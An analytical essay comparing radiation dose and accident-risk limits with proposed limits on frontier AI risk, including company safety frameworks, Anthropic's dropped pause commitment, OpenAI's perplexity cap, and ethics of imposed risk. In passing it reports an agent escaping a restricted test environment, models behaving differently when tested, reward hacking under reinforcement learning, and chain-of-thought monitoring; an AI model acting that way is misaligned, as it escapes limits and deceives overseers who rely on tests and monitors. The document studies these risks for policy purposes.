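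British regulators use numerical bands similar to ICRP's three. The Health and Safety Executive regards a risk of death above one in 1,000 a year for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as normally intolerable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Operators must reduce risks between these levels as far as is reasonably practicable. For accidents at nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation sets a basic level that sites should meet and a stricter objective. Its inspectors do not normally ask for more once a site meets the objective. These are guides to inspectors' judgment, and meeting them does not remove the legal duty to reduce risk.

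The American goals, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted in 1986, define acceptable risk from reactors relative to the other risks people face. For people living near a reactor, accidents should add no more than 0.1% to either the risk of sudden accidental death or the risk of dying of cancer.

| Criterion | Whose death it concerns | Highest annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| ICRP risk constraint | A worker, from one source | 1 in 5,000 |
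| ICRP risk constraint | A member of the public, from one source | 1 in 100,000 |
| British basic level | Anyone outside a nuclear site | 1 in 10,000 |
| British objective | Anyone outside a nuclear site | 1 in a million |
| US goal for prompt deaths | An average person within about a mile | About 1 in 2 million |
| US goal for cancer deaths | An average person within about 10 miles | About 1 in 500,000 |

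The American figures are the strictest if we discount the British objective, which is only an aspiration, but they are goals for the regulator, not conditions that each reactor must prove it meets. They also leave out much of the harm an accident can do. Radiation at Fukushima killed nobody immediately, so the accident would barely count against the goal for prompt deaths, although it drove around 150,000 people from their homes.

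A single risk figure can be the same for a likely small dose and an unlikely fatal one, so British inspectors also use a sliding scale. Accidents that would give someone outside the site 1–10 mSv should happen less than once every 10 years at a given facility, and accidents that would give more than 1,000 mSv should happen less than once every 10,000 years.

### Accidents that kill many people at once

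Individual risk does not depend on how many people share it. If a plant has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that kills everyone nearby, each neighbor's risk is one in a million whether 10 people live there or a million do. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths takes the population into account, but ICRP considers this misleading for rare accidents. With a million neighbors, the expected number of deaths is one a year, but the actual number will be either none or a million. The calculation also treats frequent small accidents and rare large ones as equally bad if they kill the same number of people on average, and many people would disagree.

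Regulators deal with this by setting criteria for societal risk. An analyst draws a curve showing, for each number of deaths N, how often accidents are likely to kill at least N people. The regulator draws a line on the same graph, and a site exceeds the criterion if its curve rises above that line. The Health and Safety Executive has published one point for such a line: an accident killing 50 or more people should have a chance of no more than one in 5,000 a year. Analysts often extend this point into a line by assuming that an accident ten times as deadly should be ten times less likely. The Dutch guideline for hazardous industrial sites requires such an accident to be 100 times less likely.

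| Deaths in one accident | Line through the British point | Dutch guideline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in a billion a year |

Britain sets a stricter figure for nuclear sites than its general one. The chance of an accident that eventually kills 100 or more people should be below one in 100,000 a year, with an objective of one in 10 million.

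The Dutch slope reflects a strong aversion to large disasters, but no operating record could confirm a probability of one in a billion. The lines can also reject a site that causes fewer deaths on average than a site they allow. Suppose one site has a one in 9,000 chance each year of an accident that kills exactly 100 people, and no other risk. It fails the British line, although it causes an average of 0.011 deaths a year. A second site that stays just under the line for every number of deaths up to 1,000 passes, with an average of about 0.07. Because the criteria apply to each site separately, a country that builds ten times as many sites can accept ten times the total risk and still meet them.

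### Whether the limits are too strict or too lax

The Breakthrough Institute's *Drawing the Line*, a policy paper from an American think tank, argues that current US rules spend money on reducing negligible doses. It would exempt doses below 1 mSv a year from regulation, use optimization to keep public doses below 10 mSv and worker doses below 20 mSv, and set a single limit of 50 mSv for both groups. The paper does not try to overturn the linear no-threshold model, because doing so would be contentious and might settle nothing. It notes that 10 mSv is comparable to the largest differences in natural background plus a moderate allowance for human sources.

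This position is coherent because a limit is a value judgment, and someone can accept that small doses cause some cancers but still think the money would do more good elsewhere. But at 5% per sievert, a member of the public who received 10 mSv a year for 70 years would have a 3.5% risk of fatal cancer. ICRP considered about the same lifetime risk only just tolerable for workers, who are adults with wages, training and dose monitoring. The public includes children and people who gain nothing from the source. People also tolerate many natural risks that they would not let a company impose on them, which weakens the comparison with natural background.

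Others can argue that the limits are too lax. Receiving 1 mSv a year for 70 years would give a person about a one in 290 risk of fatal cancer, whereas American regulators generally try to keep the lifetime cancer risk from a toxic waste site below one in 10,000. For a worker, 20 mSv a year carries an annual risk of about one in 1,250, close to the level Britain considers intolerable. If low doses are twice as harmful as ICRP assumes, as some results from the INWORKS study of nuclear workers suggest, a working life at 20 mSv a year would carry a risk of about 7%, not far below the 8.6% that ICRP rejected in 1990.

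The usual reply is that hardly anyone receives a dose near the limit. ICRP expected its system to ensure that workers rarely approached a lifetime dose of 1 sievert, and most neighbors of American nuclear facilities receive about a hundredth of the public limit or less. This reply is good as long as something other than the limit keeps doses low. The United States still has the worker limit that ICRP judged too high in 1990. If it abolishes ALARA, it will depend more on that limit, on the graded duties that replace ALARA, and on operators' own reasons for keeping doses down.

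## Limits on the risk from frontier AI

A dose limit caps the total dose that one person may receive from all regulated sources, and an inspector can check it against a worker's records. Nobody keeps such records for AI, so the limits that companies and researchers have proposed for frontier models apply to risk or capability instead. A risk threshold is a stated likelihood and severity of harm above which a risk is not accepted. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers extra safeguards or a halt. A capability cap would stop developers from building models above a set level of ability until they met some condition, even if they already had good safeguards.

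| Type of limit | Example | What happens when a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than one in 10,000 | The developer reduces the risk or does not go ahead |
| Capability threshold | The model can guide a novice through making a known biological weapon | The developer may go ahead once it has the matching safeguards |
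| Capability cap | The model predicts text better than an agreed score | Developers wait until they can monitor such models well enough |

A risk threshold is the closest of the three to radiation practice, since ICRP's risk constraint for accidents is also a maximum probability of harm. A capability threshold is more like a rule that reactors above a certain size must have a containment building. A capability cap resembles the testing of a new reactor, in which the operator raises the power in steps and holds it at each step until the tests succeed.

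### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the companies reduced them. They could define the thresholds by capability, by estimated risk or in other ways, and the leading companies mostly chose capability. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that companies should begin with risk.

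The main argument for risk thresholds is that capability is only a rough indicator of danger. A model that can explain how to make a toxin is more dangerous if many people want to make one and can access the model, and less dangerous if society has good defenses. A company that asks only whether a capability could lead to disaster, and ignores how likely this is, may set its threshold too strictly. It may also be strict about biology and lax about hacking without noticing. With a risk threshold, it can hold both to the same limit on expected deaths or dollars of damage. Setting that limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at its test results and then decide that the risk is acceptable.

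Koessler and colleagues still recommend that companies base most decisions on capability thresholds, because they can test a model's abilities much more reliably than they can estimate its risk. The risk threshold would help set the capability threshold. A company or regulator would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then map the ways a model could lead to the harm, and work out how capable a model could be before the risk exceeded that level.

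Suppose, for example, that a regulator lets a model add at most one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts believe that 50 groups a year seriously attempt such an attack, and that each has a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The added risk is

number of groups × increase in each group's chance of success

With 50 groups, the limit is reached when each group's chance rises by 0.2 in 100,000, so the capability threshold should be set where a model makes attackers one-fifth more likely to succeed. With only five groups, a model could triple each group's chance before reaching the limit. The developer would have to turn either figure into something it can test, such as how far novices get through a laboratory procedure with the model's help.

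Nobody knows whether the right number of groups is five or 50. Because of this kind of uncertainty, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. There have been few incidents to learn from, and companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence about attackers. A strict rule would also reward a company for producing a low estimate. For now, they suggest, exceeding a risk threshold could oblige a company to commission deeper tests from outsiders, or to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release.

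This is sensible while the estimates are so poor, but it leaves companies a lot of discretion. Under their proposal, a company could keep a capability threshold that appears too lax by its own estimates, if it had good reasons to think the estimates unreliable or the benefits substantial. A company that wants to sell a model will usually be able to find such reasons. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds, and suggest that regulators may have to make their own estimates to check those of companies.

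A regulator would find little agreement among other industries on acceptable risk. Many industries use a limit of one death in a million per year for the risk to an individual. But the acceptable probabilities that Koessler and colleagues cite for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, a factor of 100,000. They think AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because no other industry offers comparable benefits.

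In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, put more emphasis on acting before the evidence is complete. They recommend "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a margin of safety for errors in the estimates. They also recommend comparing a model with an appropriate base case to judge whether it adds minimal or substantial risk, and supplementing numerical estimates with qualitative ones. Their recommendations cover eight categories of risk, from weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and economic disruption.

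In the example above, a regulator who wanted a margin of safety would assume 50 groups and set the stricter threshold. If the true number were five, that threshold would hold back some models that were well within the acceptable risk. The regulator would still not know the true number, but would have decided in advance who bears the consequences of that uncertainty.

### What developers say they will accept

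Developers have published many thresholds but almost no risk tolerances, which are statements of how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%.

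The companies did particularly badly on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. Several frameworks describe the harm to be avoided, but none combines its severity with a probability.

| Developer | Harm described in its framework | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
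| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | Not stated |
| Meta | A list of outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", which it does not define | Not stated |

A radiation rule written this way would name cancer as the harm to avoid but set no dose limit. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would release a model with a 1% chance of killing thousands of people, or withhold it even if the chance were one in a million. No company explained how it chose the level of risk it would tolerate, and hardly any had sought outside advice or public input on it.

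Most of the capability thresholds were vague too. Many companies promised to act if a model gave "meaningful uplift" to an attacker, but did not say how much help would be meaningful. OpenAI set a more precise threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. It was an improvement as large as the one from o1 to o3, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 and sustained for several months. No company gave a similar figure for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions).

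There are reasons for caution about the exact scores. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do, and another evaluator might draw the line between a 25% and a 50% answer elsewhere. Their organization, SaferAI, developed the risk management template behind the criteria and helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Meta ranked slightly above Google DeepMind, whereas two other assessments that consider more than written commitments put Google DeepMind well ahead. The scores also predate Anthropic's repeated revisions of its policy in 2026, so Anthropic's score does not describe the version now in force. But anyone can check the finding on risk tolerance by looking for a probability in the frameworks.

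### An event that kills everyone

Even if developers did state a probability, it would matter a great deal whether it referred to one person's risk or to the whole population's. ICRP's risk constraint for a member of the public is a one in 100,000 chance of death per year from one source. Suppose an AI system has exactly that chance per year of killing everyone on Earth. Each person's risk is then one in 100,000, which is less than a tenth of the average American's risk of dying on the road. The system meets the constraint. But about 8.2 billion people are alive, so

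8.2 billion × 1/100,000 = 82,000 expected deaths a year

A nuclear plant that imposed the same risk on 10,000 neighbors would cause an average of one death every ten years. An individual limit treats the two cases as equal.

The average of 82,000 also does not show how the deaths would occur. In nearly every year nobody would die, and then everyone would die at once. After an accident at one plant, doctors can treat the injured and the regulator can inspect similar plants and change the rules, but extinction would leave nobody to do any of this and no later generations.

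Societal-risk criteria, which allow deadlier accidents only at lower probabilities, are meant to cover what limits on individual risk miss. But regulators designed them for accidents that kill tens to thousands of people. Extending the line through the British point to 8.2 billion deaths gives a maximum probability of about one in 820 billion per year. The Dutch guideline gives about one in 67 sextillion (67 followed by 21 zeros). No evidence could show that an AI system met either limit, so applying them would amount to a ban. Somebody would have to choose a limit for extinction directly and explain how much worse they consider extinction than other disasters.

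The individual constraint might still rule out a lot. If we spread the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment evenly over a century, and treat all of it as a risk of death, each person's risk is about one in 2,000 a year, or 50 times ICRP's constraint. However, that estimate covers all future AI, while the constraint applies to a single source.

### Five developers and one shared limit

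Suppose a public authority decides that the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone must not exceed one in 100,000 a year. Five developers each apply this limit to their own models, and each honestly estimates its risk at 0.8 in 100,000. Each developer is within the limit, but their combined risk depends on how far their possible failures overlap.

| How the five risks overlap | Total chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Compared with the shared limit |
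|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 4 in 100,000 | 328,000 | 4 times as high |
| Half of each developer's risk has one common cause | 2.4 in 100,000 | 197,000 | 2.4 times as high |
| Complete overlap | 0.8 in 100,000 | 66,000 | Within the limit |

The failures would overlap completely only if every catastrophe that one developer's models could cause would happen anyway because of the others' models. An authority that couldn't measure the overlap would have to assume there was none and give each developer a fifth of the total, or 0.2 in 100,000. Even that could be too much if competition makes all five developers less careful and they leave this effect out of their risk estimates.

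Overlap is less reassuring for catastrophes that people survive. Imagine that five models each run the hospitals of a different city, and each has a 1% chance per year of a serious failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five models fail in the same year is one in 10 billion. If the models share a flaw that always makes them fail together, the chance is one in 100. The average number of failures is the same, but in the second case a city whose model fails can't send its patients to any of the others. Developers train their models in similar ways and on similar data, so shared flaws are plausible.

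Other industries have found ways to add up risks. Koessler and colleagues describe how American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers to the public from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic releases and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, about the same total. Radiation regulators similarly allow for multiple operators by setting the constraint for a single source below the public limit, partly to leave room for other sources.

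The same approach is harder to apply to AI. A neighbor of a power station rarely receives large doses from many other sources, whereas every frontier model with worldwide effects adds to the risk of the same 8.2 billion people. Each new developer would therefore leave less of the permitted risk for the others. The authority would have to decide whether a company with a billion users deserves a larger share than one with a million, and whether to reserve some for companies that don't exist yet. It would also have to stop developers from claiming a new allowance for each version of a model.

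A limit on the harm expected within 12 months would fit easily into a company's yearly planning, but Koessler and colleagues point out that it could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Because the companies estimate their own risks, the easiest way for a developer to stay within a small share is to lower its estimate.

### Why Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise

Anthropic's original 2023 policy tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place. It was meant to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever anyone else did. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. The current policy separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

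Anthropic argued that this is a collective action problem, because careful developers who paused alone would let careless ones set the pace and would lose their own ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also said that a company acting alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards in Anthropic's earlier policy, such as security against the most capable state attackers.

The five-developer example shows how this could happen. If one company stops, the total risk falls from 4 to 3.2 in 100,000, which is still more than three times the shared limit. If the other four then rush to win its customers and each company's risk rises by a quarter, the total returns to 4, and the company has given up its business without making anybody safer. But if the others' behavior doesn't change, stopping prevents an average of about 66,000 deaths a year. The strength of Anthropic's argument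 therefore depends on how competitors would respond, and there is little direct evidence of that because no leading developer has stopped for long.

Chris Painter of METR warned that without fixed triggers, the danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. Others had described the general problem before Anthropic changed its policy. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues noted that if companies take their competitors' expected models into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry over time. They also noted that one company's demanding commitment makes it harder for others to claim that such commitments are impractical. Anthropic gave up some of that influence when it dropped its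 promise.

One argument for the change is that a company that has promised to stop has a strong motive to conclude that its models are still below the threshold. An admission that the risk is high may be more useful to the public than a promise that holds only as long as the company never makes that admission. Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk in August 2026, and it might have been more reluctant to do so if a higher rating could have forced it to stop. This is speculative, since the new rating was still only "low".

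Radiation law has no exception for competition. If other plants already give a neighbor the full 1 mSv a year, a new operator can't argue that the neighbor will exceed the limit anyway. But a radiation regulator can order the other plants to reduce their releases, so the new operator doesn't have to choose between breaking the rule and losing the market to a competitor that breaks it. Anthropic has no such authority over its competitors. Its argument from competition is therefore a good reason to want a shared limit, but a weaker reason for a company to go ahead without one, because every other company can make the same argument.

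### OpenAI's proposal to cap capability

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of shared limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use the comparison to inform common safety standards. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026), also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes its two principles, that the limits should evolve and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each one.

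Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model repeatedly guesses the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token, and

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. According to KIberblick's German news article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI tested its models on its internal code, and GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of 2.7. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2.0, but does not know what they will be.

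Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a certain line until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to current chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehavior in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki expects today's main methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, and expects models to become more aware that they are being tested. If so, developers could not rely on capability tests alone, because a model might behave differently when tested and the tests might not cover its new abilities.

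Under this approach, a developer would know that it was approaching the limit, because it can forecast the loss before it finishes training. Perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks it much better than computing power alone. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

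But companies can't simply compare their published figures. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120, but one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180. Their losses per token are then 0.92 and 0.67. The second model would have passed the window that concerns Pachocki, while the first would still be far from it. Developers could fix this by measuring the loss per character. They would also need a common test text, since OpenAI's competitors can't use its internal code, and would have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

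A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a cap slightly beyond GPT-4, that cap would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025.

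Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan shares the concern behind the proposal and writes that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems build ever more capable successors and people lose track of the process. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning and writes that a limit based on it would have drawbacks that a complete system of pacing would need to address. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning.

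Because of that incentive, a cap could make models more dangerous. Reinforcement learning has alignment problems of its own, since a model may learn to earn the reward in ways its developers did not intend. Lorica cites another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models. Capability might then jump as soon as the cap ended. A cap could still use several measures, and Pachocki did propose "perplexity and other measurements". A cap that also covered performance after reinforcement learning would be harder to avoid, but it would depend on the capability tests that perplexity was supposed to make less necessary.

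OpenAI has left the most difficult details open. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes calls the post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because OpenAI published commercially sensitive figures to start the discussion. It also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Like Anthropic, it concludes that cautious companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind.

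A cap would hold every developer that accepted it to the same limit, which would remove some of the pressure to race. It would not limit the total risk, which also depends on how many companies build models up to the cap, how many people use them and what safeguards they have. It would also be less permanent than a dose limit. When a power station installs better shielding, its workers' doses fall and their dose limit stays the same. Under OpenAI's proposal, better monitoring would allow developers to build more capable models, so the risk might never fall. Whether it fell would depend on how demanding the milestones were and whether developers themselves decided when they had met them.

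## The ethical arguments for joining net benefit to individual limits

Radiation protection combines two ways of judging a risk, and they can conflict. Justification and optimization mostly concern total welfare, because both allow benefits to some people to outweigh harm to others. Dose limits protect each person from bearing too much of that harm, regardless of total welfare. A regulator applying both to AI would need a reason for combining them that holds even for a catastrophe that could kill everyone.

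### The four values in ICRP Publication 138

ICRP gave advice for 90 years before explaining the ethics behind it in any detail. In ICRP's Publication 138, *Ethical foundations of the system of radiological protection*, Cho, Cantone and colleagues (2018) reviewed its recommendations and identified four core values. Beneficence and non-maleficence, which ICRP treats as one value, mean doing good and avoiding harm. Prudence means choosing carefully without full knowledge of the consequences, as regulators do when they assume that even small doses carry some risk. Justice covers the fair distribution of advantages and disadvantages, compensation for losses, and fair procedures. Dignity means that every person deserves respect, including for their ability to make informed and uncoerced decisions.

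Beneficence is the main value behind justification. ICRPaedia's *Beneficence*, which reproduces part of Publication 138, recommends that comparisons of benefits and harms go beyond health effects and economic costs, and be open about what they include and where people disagree. Justice is the main value behind the numerical restrictions. According to ICRPaedia's *Justice*, constraints and reference levels serve equity by narrowing the range of doses among people in the same situation. Dose limits serve equal rights by guaranteeing that nobody in a given category bears more risk than society tolerates. Constraints therefore bring some fairness into optimization, so it isn't purely about total welfare.

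Publication 138 partly answers an older criticism. Sumner and Gilmour (1995), in *Radiation Protection and Moral Theory*, argued that the principle of justification seemed to come from utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. Shrader-Frechette and Persson (2001), in *Ethical Problems in Radiation Protection*, made a similar argument and added that ICRP's principles and recommendations never mentioned human rights. ICRP now refers to equal rights and quotes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. However, ICRP was explaining rules it already had, and organizations can usually find good values to support their existing rules.

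### The argument in four premises

ICRP does not set out a single argument for its three principles, but we can reconstruct one:

1. It is wrong to expose people to a risk unless the activity does more good than harm overall.
2. If the activity does more good than harm, the people in charge must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonable.
3. No total benefit, however large, justifies imposing more than a certain level of risk on one person.
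4. An activity that meets these conditions may go ahead even if some of the people exposed to it have not consented.

An activity is therefore permissible if and only if it passes all three tests of net benefit, reasonable reduction and individual limits. Without premise 4, which is easy to overlook, few power stations could open, because at least one neighbor would usually object.

Premise 1 does not specify whose benefits can offset whose harms. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethics and radiation protection* distinguishes two ways of weighing them. Collective weighing requires the sum of everyone's benefits to exceed the sum of everyone's risks, while individual weighing requires each person's benefits to exceed that person's own risks. Doctors traditionally weigh risks individually, and risk analysts usually weigh them collectively. ICRP's principle of justification allows collective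 weighing, because it accepts benefits to society as a reason for exposing an individual.

Egalitarians, who give priority to equal treatment, object that this lets a majority use other people as a means to its own ends. Shrader-Frechette and Persson give the example of nuclear waste. They expected the canisters to stay intact for only several hundred years, so the greatest risk would fall on people who never used the electricity. Utilitarians reply that perfectly equal protection is impossible and that pursuing it would use money that could help more people elsewhere. Shrader-Frechette and Persson suggest that compensation and consent might make up for the inequality. The egalitarian objection is a reason to add to premise 1 rather than reject it, since hardly anyone defends exposing unwilling people to an activity that does more harm than good.

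The main objection to premise 2 is that it allows safety to be traded for money. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that no amount of money can compensate for some harms, such as death. But a rule against all such trades would require unlimited spending on the smallest risk. A better criticism is that the people who decide what is reasonable often don't pay for the harm. Many countries cap the compensation that a nuclear operator owes after an accident. Defenders of the caps say that an accident large enough to exceed them is very unlikely, but Shrader-Frechette and Persson ask why the industry then needs protection from the claims. Premise 2 is sound as long as "reasonable" counts harm to other people in full, whether or not the operator would have to pay for it.

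### Why a limit should block a larger benefit

Suppose a company can carry out a repair in two ways. One expert welder could do it alone and receive 60 mSv, or ten less experienced workers could share it and receive 10 mSv each. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, the first plan causes 0.003 expected deaths and the second causes 0.005. ICRP's limit of 50 mSv in a single year rules out the first plan. A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, will ask what justifies a limit that increases expected deaths.

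One reply is that limits produce better results in the long run. A manager who wants the repair finished cheaply may underestimate the welder's dose, and an inspector can check a fixed number more easily than a calculation of total welfare. This is a good reason to have limits, but if everybody knew the calculation was correct, it would not explain why the first plan is wrong.

The other reply is that the welder and the ten workers are separate people. The welder would bear a 0.3% risk of fatal cancer under the first plan, while each of the ten would bear 0.05% under the second. The ten smaller risks add up to more than the welder's, but no one person bears the total, so each of the ten has less to complain about than the welder does.

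How convincing this is depends on what is at stake. If the repair would save a thousand lives, few people would insist on the limit. ICRP also lets informed volunteers take higher doses to save lives in an emergency. Premise 3 is therefore easier to defend as a rule about imposed risk in ordinary circumstances than as an absolute prohibition.

The level of the limit raises a separate fairness problem. ICRP guarantees equal treatment only within a category, and in a single year a worker may receive 50 times the dose allowed for a member of the public. The usual defense is that workers knowingly accept the risk and are paid more for it. Shrader-Frechette and Persson dispute both points. They cite American studies from the early 1980s in which workers who were white, male, young, unionized and college-educated received extra pay for dangerous work, while others did not. They also argue that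 people with little education and few other job options, such as many Native American uranium miners, did not consent freely.

Informed consent also requires workers to know the risk they are accepting. Shrader-Frechette (2007) argues that they typically don't know their total risk, because each limit covers only one source or one class of exposure, such as workplace or medical exposure. The wage studies are old, and many nuclear workers now have training and a personal dose record. But signing an employment contract is still weak evidence that someone has accepted a particular risk of cancer.

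### Imposing a risk without consent

Someone who starts from individual rights will object most strongly to premise 4. The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that everyone has an absolute right not to be given cancer by other people, and a right to informed control over the conditions that might cause it. On this view, a net benefit to society doesn't justify violating these rights, since human life is not something to trade on a market. ICRP accepts part of this view for research. According to ICRPaedia's *Dignity*, ICRP gives volunteers an equal right to accept or refuse the risk. It gives the neighbors of a power station a chance to participate in the decision, but no right to refuse.

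Nearly everything we do puts somebody at risk, so if each person could veto any risk, however small, nobody could drive a car or heat a house with gas. But if small risks don't count, a company could impose a great many of them on the same people.

Hansson proposed a compromise in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. I may endanger you by driving because you may do the same to me, and we are both better off with roads. This replaces individual consent with a fairness condition. It is stricter than ICRP's principles because a large benefit to other people isn't enough to justify the exposure.

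### Contractualism and the transmitter room

Contractualists try to explain what people owe one another without adding up benefits across persons. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if every principle that allows it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains that people may object only on their own behalf, so many small complaints cannot combine to outweigh one large one. An objection to a principle is reasonable only if the alternatives would not give someone else a stronger objection.

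In Scanlon's best-known example, equipment at a television station has fallen on a technician, Jones, who is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon holds that the station must rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. A utilitarian who added up the viewers' disappointment would let Jones suffer if the audience were large enough.

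Jones's injury is certain, whereas most of the harm from radiation is a matter of chance. Contractualists disagree about when to assess a person's complaint in such cases. Those who take an *ex ante* view judge each person's prospects before anyone runs the risk, so a one in 1,000 chance of death gives a person only a thousandth of the complaint that certain death would. Those who take an *ex post* view judge the outcomes, so if a policy is practically certain to kill somebody, they count that person's full complaint, even though nobody yet knows who it will be.

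Johann Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) defends the *ex ante* view with an example that Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) examines in detail. In the example, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive one of three vaccines. The scores below use Rüger's scale, on which death is 0, life with a paralyzed leg is 8 and full health is 10.

| Vaccine | Result | Each child's expected score |
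|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralyzed leg | 8 |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | 9.99 |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 known children die | 10 for most, 0 for the 1,000 |

About 1,000 children would die with either Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3. On the *ex post* view, Vaccine 1 is better than both, because losing a life is worse than losing the use of a leg. Frick prefers Vaccine 2 because we would choose it for an only child's own sake, and the same is true of each of the million children. Afterwards we could tell every family that we had done what was best for their child, given what we knew. We could not say this to the families of the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 was certain to fail. Scanlon originally took the *ex post* view but later changed his position, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

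Rüger thinks Frick's *ex ante* view gives too much importance to whether we know who the victims will be. In one of Rüger's examples, a villain has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes. You can let the villain kill the hostage in the weakest box, or let the other 25 suffer permanent injuries that lower their well-being scores from 10 to 9.5. If you can see who is in the weakest box, any contractualist will save that person. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a higher expected score when the villain kills the one (9.62) than when the villain injures the 25 (9.52), so on Frick's view you should let the killing happen. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change the answer. The *ex ante* view gives the same result as adding up everyone's well-being, which contractualists wanted to avoid.

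*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a basic dilemma for contractualism. If *ex post* complaints count, the risks of most public policies are hard to justify. If only *ex ante* complaints count, it is unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis. Some philosophers combine the two kinds of complaint. They might allow a city's ambulances to speed, even though this will predictably kill a few pedestrians, but forbid a driver to run over a particular pedestrian to save five passengers.

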